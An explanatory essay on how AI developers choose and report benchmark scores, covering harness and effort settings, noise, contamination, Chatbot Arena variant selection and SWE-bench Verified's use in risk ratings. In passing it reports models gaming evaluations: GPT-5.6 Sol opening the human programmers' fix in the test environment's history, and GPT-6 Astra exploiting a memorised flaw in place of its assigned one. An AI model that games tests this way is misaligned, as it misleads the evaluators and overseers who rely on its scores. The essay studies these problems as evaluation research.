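# How AI labs choose headline capability metrics, and how the choice shapes perceived risk

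## How a capability score is made and where it is published

AI developers test each new model before release and publish some of the results. Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare models. A developer may report dozens of benchmark scores for one model, but its announcement opens with one or a few, which are the model's headline metrics.

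Benchmarks steered AI research long before chatbots existed. In 1987 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a speech-to-text benchmark on which the best AI systems did no better than crude statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped cause a long decline in interest and funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures.

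People now also use capability scores as evidence of danger. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who defend computer networks and to people who attack them, so a high score on a hacking test matters to both. Who chooses the headline score, and what do readers infer from it about danger?

### One score from start to finish

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, and reported that it scored 80.1% on a science test called GPQA Diamond. That score depends on many decisions.

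A capability score depends on the choice of tasks. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers and worth about half a percentage point. According to Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on other companies' models, the questions selected were those that the experts who checked them answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. The score therefore measures how well a model answers questions that separate experts from clever non-experts, which is narrower than its ability in science as a whole.

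Running the test also requires a harness, often called a scaffold, which is the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and how its answers are collected. For a multiple-choice exam, the harness is little more than a question template and a few settings, but even these vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found four different templates. Two of the four include an instruction to think step by step. The default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, is 0 in one implementation, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other.

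OpenAI also had to choose a reasoning setting. The gpt-oss models have three, and a higher one makes the model write a longer chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without tools, the larger model scored 67.1% at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. The card's main charts show scores at the high setting, and a later table gives scores at all three.

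The number of attempts matters as much. The 80.1% is a "pass@1" score, which credits the model for what it gets right in a single attempt. Under "pass@4", a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports both scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reconstruct how a program works without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

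If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%, of tasks within four attempts. The real figure is far lower, so most of Sol's failures must come from tasks it fails repeatedly. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again, so the four-attempt figure is the relevant one for attacks. A customer who cannot check the answer has to rely on the single-attempt figure.

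The next step is grading. For a multiple-choice exam, a short program looks for the chosen letter in the model's reply. For coding tasks, a set of automatic tests runs the code. For open questions, a second language model often grades the answer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can change the score noticeably. Automatic graders can also give scores that are too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and reported that many of the changes were not good enough to merge.

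The final result is a single percentage, usually published without a margin of error. Readers can estimate the margin from the standard error, which for a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80.1% on 198 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points. A new set of 198 similar questions could plausibly have produced a score anywhere from about 75% to 86%, so the decimal in 80.1% adds almost no information.

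### How far the conditions move the result

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high effort on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a trade-press article on this work, attributes the range to configuration. Epoch AI's own conclusion is weaker but better supported, because the differences were not statistically significant and repeated runs of a single implementation varied just as widely. The six-point range is therefore mostly noise, which is a reason to distrust a three-point lead of one model over another. It is weak evidence that prompts matter much on a test like this.

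The harness matters a great deal to the score when the model has to act. SWE-bench Verified, which developers long used as their standard coding test, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In the procedure described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then explores the code, edits files and runs commands until it finishes or its budget runs out. The project's unit tests then grade the result. The harness determines which tools the model has, whether it is told how much budget is left and what happens when it gets stuck. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. In February 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its own harness, test environments and token limits, and when it reran key models, they scored significantly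 higher than before.

No choice of harness is neutral. A standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, but it can understate what a model does in its developer's product. A custom harness shows more of the model's ability, but the developer may be tempted to tune it until the score rises. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness.

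Effort settings produce gaps of a similar size. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis work in large companies, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low effort and 51.8 at extra-high. GPT-6 Sol scored 36.8 at extra-high, so comparing that score with Astra's low-effort score would wrongly rank Sol above Astra. More effort does not always improve results. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. It solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. They ran each task once per setting and say that chance could explain such reversals.

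OpenAI notes under its tables for Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort". This convention is defensible because a buyer can also choose the effort setting. But it raises the scores slightly, because the best result from several noisy runs is, on average, higher than the result of repeating that run.

When anyone may host a model, its score also depends on which company hosts it. In an Epoch AI chart reproduced by The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Much of that gap arose because some providers returned errors or cut replies short, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do for the scores it publishes.

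Developers apparently do not routinely inflate their results on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared published scores for the best models of eight developers with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed.) With standard errors of two to three points, the comparison would miss an exaggeration of one or two. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but that is well within chance. The comparison also covers only a simple exam, where a developer has few decisions to make. I would be less confident of the same result on coding tests, where the harness can move a score by 15 points without anybody misreporting anything.

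### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

An accurately measured score can still mislead. One reason is saturation, which happens when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is an example, and Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated". In the tables that OpenAI published with Astra, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it, a spread of about seven questions. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far the model exceeds it.

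OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw, reproduced a different published flaw from memory, and used that one instead. OpenAI concludes that the result may have been inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

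Answers can also leak during the test, which inflates the score even when the training data is clean. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, originally left each project's full edit history in the test environment, including the human programmers' fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol opened that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent gain from higher effort had come from looking up the answer.

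Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks rank the models alike. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to detect social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a commercial model. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning and report the higher BBQ score as progress on fairness.

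### Launch posts, system cards and safety cases

Scores reach the public mainly through two kinds of document. One is the launch post, which announces a model to customers and the press. The post for Astra introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and within a few lines gives three scores: 98% on a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Praise from business customers and a price list follow. The post also includes qualifications, mostly in seventeen footnotes.

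A system card is the longer document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and limits. (OpenAI called the gpt-oss document a model card because other companies would build that model into their own systems.) The scores inform the decision about release by helping the developer judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI defines its thresholds, High and Critical, by describing abilities in words. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI attaches "indicative thresholds" to particular tests and weighs the results together with expert judgement.

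The scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. One of OpenAI's tests for biological risk has 60 questions and an indicative threshold of 80%, the score of an expert consensus. Astra answered 63.3% correctly, but it refused many of the questions, and a refusal does not show that the model couldn't have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct. That score was 90.0%, which is above the threshold.

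A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In such an argument, a low capability score supports release. The gpt-oss card contains roughly this kind of argument. OpenAI trained its own model for misuse, as an attacker might, tested the result, and had an internal advisory group review the evidence. The group concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold in biology and cybersecurity.

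The same benchmark is often used both to sell a model and to assess its risks, because many of the abilities customers pay for also worry safety teams. SWE-bench Verified appears in the gpt-oss card among the coding results, where the larger model's 62.4% is a selling point, and again under "AI Self-Improvement", a risk category. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as a standard figure in model releases, then ties the tracking of such abilities to the company's risk framework.

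A marketing department and a careful safety team both want the highest score the model can reach. The safety team wants it because it needs to know what a determined user could do with the model. OpenAI describes its safety evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. Both teams will therefore accept high effort settings and repeated attempts. On ExploitBench, the model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks.

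Safety teams and customers have different interests in how a doubtful high score is handled. A safety team that treats an inflated score as real adds some unnecessary safeguards, while a customer who does so pays for an ability the model may not have. The opening paragraph of Astra's launch post reports its 100% on ExploitBench without qualification. Further down, OpenAI mentions the concern about contamination and reports a fresh test on 20 recent flaws, on which Astra scored 39.0%. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test conditions, which makes the gap between the two scores hard to interpret.

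## What 139 model launches in 2025 reported, and why

OpenAI picked three scores out of dozens for the opening lines of Astra's launch post. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek studied such choices in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), recording every benchmark that 11 leading developers named when announcing 139 models during 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks and published the list as a dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

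### What the announcements had in common

Seven of the developers are Western (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Baack and colleagues chose them for their results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and their place in Stanford's annual AI Index. The researchers read each announcement by hand. Developers reported at least one benchmark for 112 of the 139 releases. Developers often describe the same test in different words, so the researchers also sorted the benchmarks by what each benchmark's creators claim it measures, and compared those categories with the developers' labels.

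The announcements share few benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appear in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, appears in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appears in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The researchers merged different sizes of the same model before calculating these shares, which are consistent with a base of 94 announcements rather than 139. If developers chose their tests independently, two random announcements would both cite AIME 2025 only about 22% of the time.

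These figures make the field look somewhat more chaotic than it is. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from chatbots. Counting benchmarks also gives an obscure test the same weight as a famous one. But 74.5% of the announcements cite at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so a buyer comparing two chatbots would often find a test reported for both.

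Labs also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cite it present it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has used headings as broad as "text".

A growing share of benchmark authors work in the industry whose products are being tested. Across the dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers cite, industry's share is 64.5%. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and OpenAI alone cited ten of its own.

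Part of that rise may be due to survivorship bias. An in-house test from 2022 that no other company adopted would probably have dropped out of announcements by 2025, while a new in-house test from 2025 is still in the sample. The older benchmarks in the dataset may therefore be more academic than the ones that disappeared. One year of launches is not enough data to settle this, and Baack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the dataset to study longer trends.

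They also report that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, resistance to manipulation or any other safety problem. The study excluded system cards, where labs usually put such results, so this finding doesn't show whether developers ran safety tests. But far more people read launch posts than system cards, and anyone who read only the 2025 launch posts would have seen hundreds of capability scores without any safety scores.

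### Do developers choose tests to tell a story?

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work largely as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress. Their evidence is consistent with that reading, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

Saturation is the best documented of these. In 2024, developers still competed over fractions of a point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that by August 2026, none of the four leading models it surveyed had a published score on either MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian company Sarvam AI still reports both, with scores of 90.6% and 98.6% for its largest model. When all of a developer's models score in the nineties, publishing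 another such score is of little use to the developer or its customers.

New products also require new tests. During 2025, developers began to sell models that plan and carry out long tasks with software tools. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the dataset date from that year, so developers had no established one to keep using. Developers also have different customers, which affects the benchmarks they report. LiveCodeBench ranks first among models whose weights anyone can download and fourteenth among closed models. MMMU, an exam with pictures that is of no use to a company whose model reads only text, ranks second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones.

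Agarwal and Jain suggest cost as another possible reason. A multiple-choice exam is cheap to run, but a test in which a model works for hours on each task can be expensive. They have no figures on how often cost determines which results a lab reports.

Developers sometimes explain why they leave out a score. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it argued that the test no longer measured frontier coding ability, and outsiders could check that argument. Most omissions come with no explanation, and Agarwal and Jain say they could not tell from the public record whether a developer had skipped a test or had run it and kept the result private.

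These innocent explanations account well for the turnover of benchmarks and for much of the fragmentation, but less well for the labels. LiveCodeBench's programming problems take some reasoning to solve, so "reasoning" is a defensible heading, and "text" probably just separates those results from the image results in a table. It is harder to find a technical reason for moving the same test from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

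A benchmark's quality explains little about why developers choose to report it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the dataset came after that review. Developers may have had no better alternative of similar difficulty, but they could have mentioned the problem.

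The main question is whether developers tend to leave out the tests on which their models do badly. Baack and colleagues counted which benchmarks developers named but did not run the omitted ones, so their study shows how much the choices vary but not why. A stronger test would run each new model in a sample of launches on the benchmarks its competitors had cited, and check whether the missing scores were lower than the published ones.

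Benchmark creators also influence how people see the results. The papers that introduced MMMU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both present their tests as ways to track progress towards artificial general intelligence. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam first planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand", though they also warn that a high score would not by itself indicate general intelligence. When a developer cites such a test, the name can suggest danger or triumph to a reader who has never seen its questions.

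Baack and colleagues similarly argue that a high score on GPQA Diamond, the science exam from the previous section, hints at a model that has outgrown human oversight. Their reason is that the exam's creators wanted hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Readers probably don't draw that conclusion, since few people who see "GPQA Diamond" in a table know why it was written.

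### Accurate scores, misleading selections

If developers were willing to mislead by choosing which results to report, they might also inflate individual scores. Epoch AI checked eight GPQA Diamond scores and found no such inflation, and pooling the results makes the check a little stricter. The seven scores that developers published themselves are 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, counting only the error in Epoch AI's own runs. If developers generally added four or five points, the pooled comparison would have shown it. Epoch AI also checked whether developers ran the exam many times and reported the model's majority answers as if they came from a single run, and found no sign of it.

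A correct score can still mislead readers. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced with an MMLU score of 86.8%, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 score was correct, but it came from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier, and OpenAI had since released stronger versions. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo, the version then on sale, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

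Two months later OpenAI announced GPT-4o with 88.7% on MMLU. OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step, while the competing models in the same chart had answered without doing so. Under the same conditions as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed its method in the caption but did not say that the other models had been tested differently. Chan judges that specific claims about benchmark results are "almost always correct" but that headline claims are often misleading. He adds that this need not be deliberate, since it is hard to find out how good a competitor's current model is.

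Choosing which scores to publish can also make a model look weaker than it is. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro among the models that Agarwal and Jain surveyed, but it is missing from three of their other coding comparisons because Anthropic published no scores there. The gaps are wider in cybersecurity, where only two of the four leading models in the survey, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had published results on any of the hacking tests. Without scores for the other two, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, readers can't tell how dangerous those models might be to computer networks, and may wrongly take the missing scores as reassuring.

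### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

A developer can also select among versions of its own model. Chatbot Arena, a website then run by LMArena, let developers do this on a large scale. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses all the votes to estimate a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

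In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and the model reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. A press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, reported that users were puzzled because Maverick seemed no better to them than models ranked below it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena explained that Meta had entered an experimental version, different from the one it released and customised to please human voters, and that Meta "should have made it clearer". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

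Maverick was also one of the eight models in Epoch AI's check. Meta had reported 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 67.0% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the two scores agree within error. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats his remark as an admission of manipulation. The part about different models matches what happened on Chatbot Arena, but it is unclear from the quotation which other benchmarks he meant.

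Three weeks after the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested at least 27 unnamed variants on the site in the month before the launch. The researchers had sampled 5,864 match-ups between January and March and asked the models who had made them. Google had 10 private variants in the same period, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

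Testing several variants privately and publishing only the best result tends to inflate the published rating, even if the developer has no wish to cheat. Suppose a developer tests equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1200. Because the voters are only a sample, each variant's measured rating will land somewhat above or below 1200. A single variant has an even chance of landing above. With two, the higher rating is above 1200 three times out of four, because it falls below only if both do. With 27, all of them would have to fall below, and the odds against that are about 134 million to one, so the developer will almost certainly publish a rating that is too high.

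The size of the error depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one extra percentage point of the votes is worth about 7 rating points. After 1,000 votes, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. The highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve lies on average 0.56 standard errors above the mean for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. Multiplying these figures by the standard error gives the average excess in rating points:

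| Equally good variants tested | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A real test is consistent with this arithmetic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the leaderboard under different names. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, which is what roughly 1,000 votes would produce. Four other models ranked between them.

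LMArena disputed the study within days. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so their ratings do not really differ. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best of several results benefits from such meaningless differences. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues had claimed far more from their own simulation, but they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's case is stronger on the size of the effect of noise.

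LMArena also argues that the error disappears as new votes come in after the launch. But that takes time and happens only if the site keeps testing the same model, while journalists and customers see the rating on the first day. With four models within 17 points of each other, even an 11-point error can move a model up two or three places.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, separates luck from real differences between variants. It argues that if voters really do prefer one variant, finding it is not an error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good defence of private testing as long as the developer releases the variant that won. But Meta released a different one, so no number of new votes for the experimental Maverick would have shown how good the downloadable Maverick was.

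Even a model that tops the Chatbot Arena leaderboard honestly may be better only at winning votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in their models' training mix from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows how a developer with plenty of the site's data could climb this type of leaderboard without improving as much at other tasks.

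The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena answers that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It also says it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

The site, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a rating earned before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that gets an early place on the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Those rules would have caught the Maverick substitution. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a cap on private variants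 and publication of every result. Arena adopted neither, so a developer may still test as many variants as the site has room for and keep the losing scores private.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Selection and tuning are harder to rule out when a developer owns the test. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had achieved a record score on it. The public learned only with that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

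Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement in December. It then disclosed the funding but not OpenAI's ownership or access to solutions, which it explained only in early 2025, after contributors and researchers had raised questions. Many of the mathematicians had not known who they were working for. A public post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says that most contractors had expected the problems to stay entirely private.

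OpenAI's access to the answers does not prove that it used them, and its staff denied doing so. Branford and Kraft note that the promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and say the arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This overstates the problem, because Epoch AI planned to test OpenAI's models independently using the 50 withheld solutions. But that check did not yet exist when o3's record made the news, and readers did not know it was needed.

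Epoch AI concedes in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access has "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies the same access to them.

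## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that was also a risk measure

OpenAI also helped build a test that its rivals adopted. It published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and used it to advertise its models and to rate how dangerous they were. In February 2026, OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting scores on the test.

### How a bug report becomes a test

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task starts from a real bug that someone reported in an open-source Python project and a programmer later fixed. The fix came with automated tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone, and others that pass both before and after, which catch repairs that break something else. The model has no access to the tests and solves the task only if all of them pass.

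The programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests are unreliable for checking any other. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The hidden test passes only if the program issues a warning, with exact wording, that the setting is out of use. The project's programmers chose that wording in a discussion the model cannot see, so a model could fix the problem sensibly and still fail.

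OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to vague descriptions in 38.3%. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks overall, and the 500 tasks in the Verified set come from the remainder. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

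Part of that jump came from an easier mix of tasks. Fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 22% in the original. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports OpenAI's view that the original had understated what models could do. The screening also made the test less realistic, since working programmers often get vague bug reports.

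### The score that raised a risk rating

OpenAI wanted a cleaner test mainly for risk assessment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, in several areas. One area is model autonomy, the ability to act without supervision, which a model would need to improve itself or escape human control. One way for a model to be rated Medium was to carry out "well-specified coding tasks" with only basic software around it. SWE-bench Verified, which leaves out vague tasks, measures nearly the same ability. OpenAI could still release a model rated Medium, but not one that remained High after safeguards.

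SWE-bench Verified helped to decide a risk rating in January 2025. In the system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the test "elevates it to Medium" for autonomy, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating was based on a score of 61%, which o3-mini achieved with OpenAI's internal tools. With Agentless, the public harness that OpenAI used for its other models, o3-mini scored 39%. The older o1 scored 48% with Agentless and had not reached Medium for autonomy. OpenAI gave no score for o1 with the internal tools, so readers cannot tell how much of the higher rating was due to the new model and how much to the better harness.

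Using the stronger harness was still the right choice for a risk assessment, because an attacker would not pick the worst one. The choice can matter a great deal: OpenAI had pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. The o3-mini card also gives reasons for not rating the model higher. The model scored 0% on reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff, and OpenAI suspected this was partly because it kept calling a tool that did not exist.

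A chart in the o3-mini launch post shows customers a third score for the same model on the same test, 48.9% at high reasoning effort. A note beneath the chart gives the 39% and the 61% and refers readers to the system card as the "source of truth".

Anthropic also used the test both to advertise capability and to assess risk. Its *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) advertised a score of 49%, against 45% for the previous best model. In its safety documents, Anthropic included a hard subset of the same tasks in its risk evaluations, first under autonomy in May 2025 and then under automated AI research in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The subset was still in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card in February 2026, the month OpenAI stopped using the test.

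OpenAI had meanwhile rearranged its risk categories. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that long-range autonomy became a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for it. The coding test moved to the AI self-improvement category.

### What the first audit found

The scores rose quickly and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024. That December, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 71.7%, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Announces ‘o3’ Reasoning Model*. The best published score was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026. These figures give only a rough history because developers used different harnesses and sometimes dropped tasks that would not run on their machines (OpenAI tested o3-mini on 477 of the 500).

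OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

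*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), provides an outside check. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. Without access to OpenAI's post, the model flagged both of the faulty tasks that OpenAI had described in detail. Removing the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised average scores by 9.9% and changed some models' rankings. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 serious flaws the model reported in this benchmark and confirmed 23.

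OpenAI's audit did not review the tasks a model passed, so it could find tests that were too strict but would miss tests that had let wrong solutions pass. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and colleagues that 5.2% of the Verified tasks, or about 26, had tests too weak to catch wrong solutions.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could give details of a task's text and fix from its identification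 number alone. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the share of the 500 tasks that each model had memorised remains unknown.

### Two errors that do not cancel

Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is, while contamination has the opposite effect. The two errors could offset each other only by chance.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 80 of which have tests that reject every solution except the original one. A model has memorised the original solutions to a quarter of the sound tasks and a quarter of the faulty ones, so it always passes those 125. It fails the 60 faulty tasks among the other 375, which leaves 315 that depend on skill. If the model's real success rate is 70%, it solves about 220 of these and scores 69.1% overall. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

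| Real success rate | Score with faulty tests only | Score with memorised answers only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| 70% | 58.8% | 77.5% | 69.1% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 81.7% |

The errors nearly cancel for the middle model, but the weak model looks ten points better than it is and the strong one eight points worse. A real improvement of 50 points therefore appears as about 32. This pattern is awkward for a safety team because the score exaggerates the ability of weak models, which have more failures for memorised answers to hide, and understates that of strong models, which have more correct solutions for faulty tests to reject.

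Contamination also differs from model to model. A model that had memorised nothing and had a real success rate of 82% would score 68.9% on this benchmark, almost the same as the 70% model in the table. It would be clearly better than that model on new, private code, but nobody could have predicted that from the scores.

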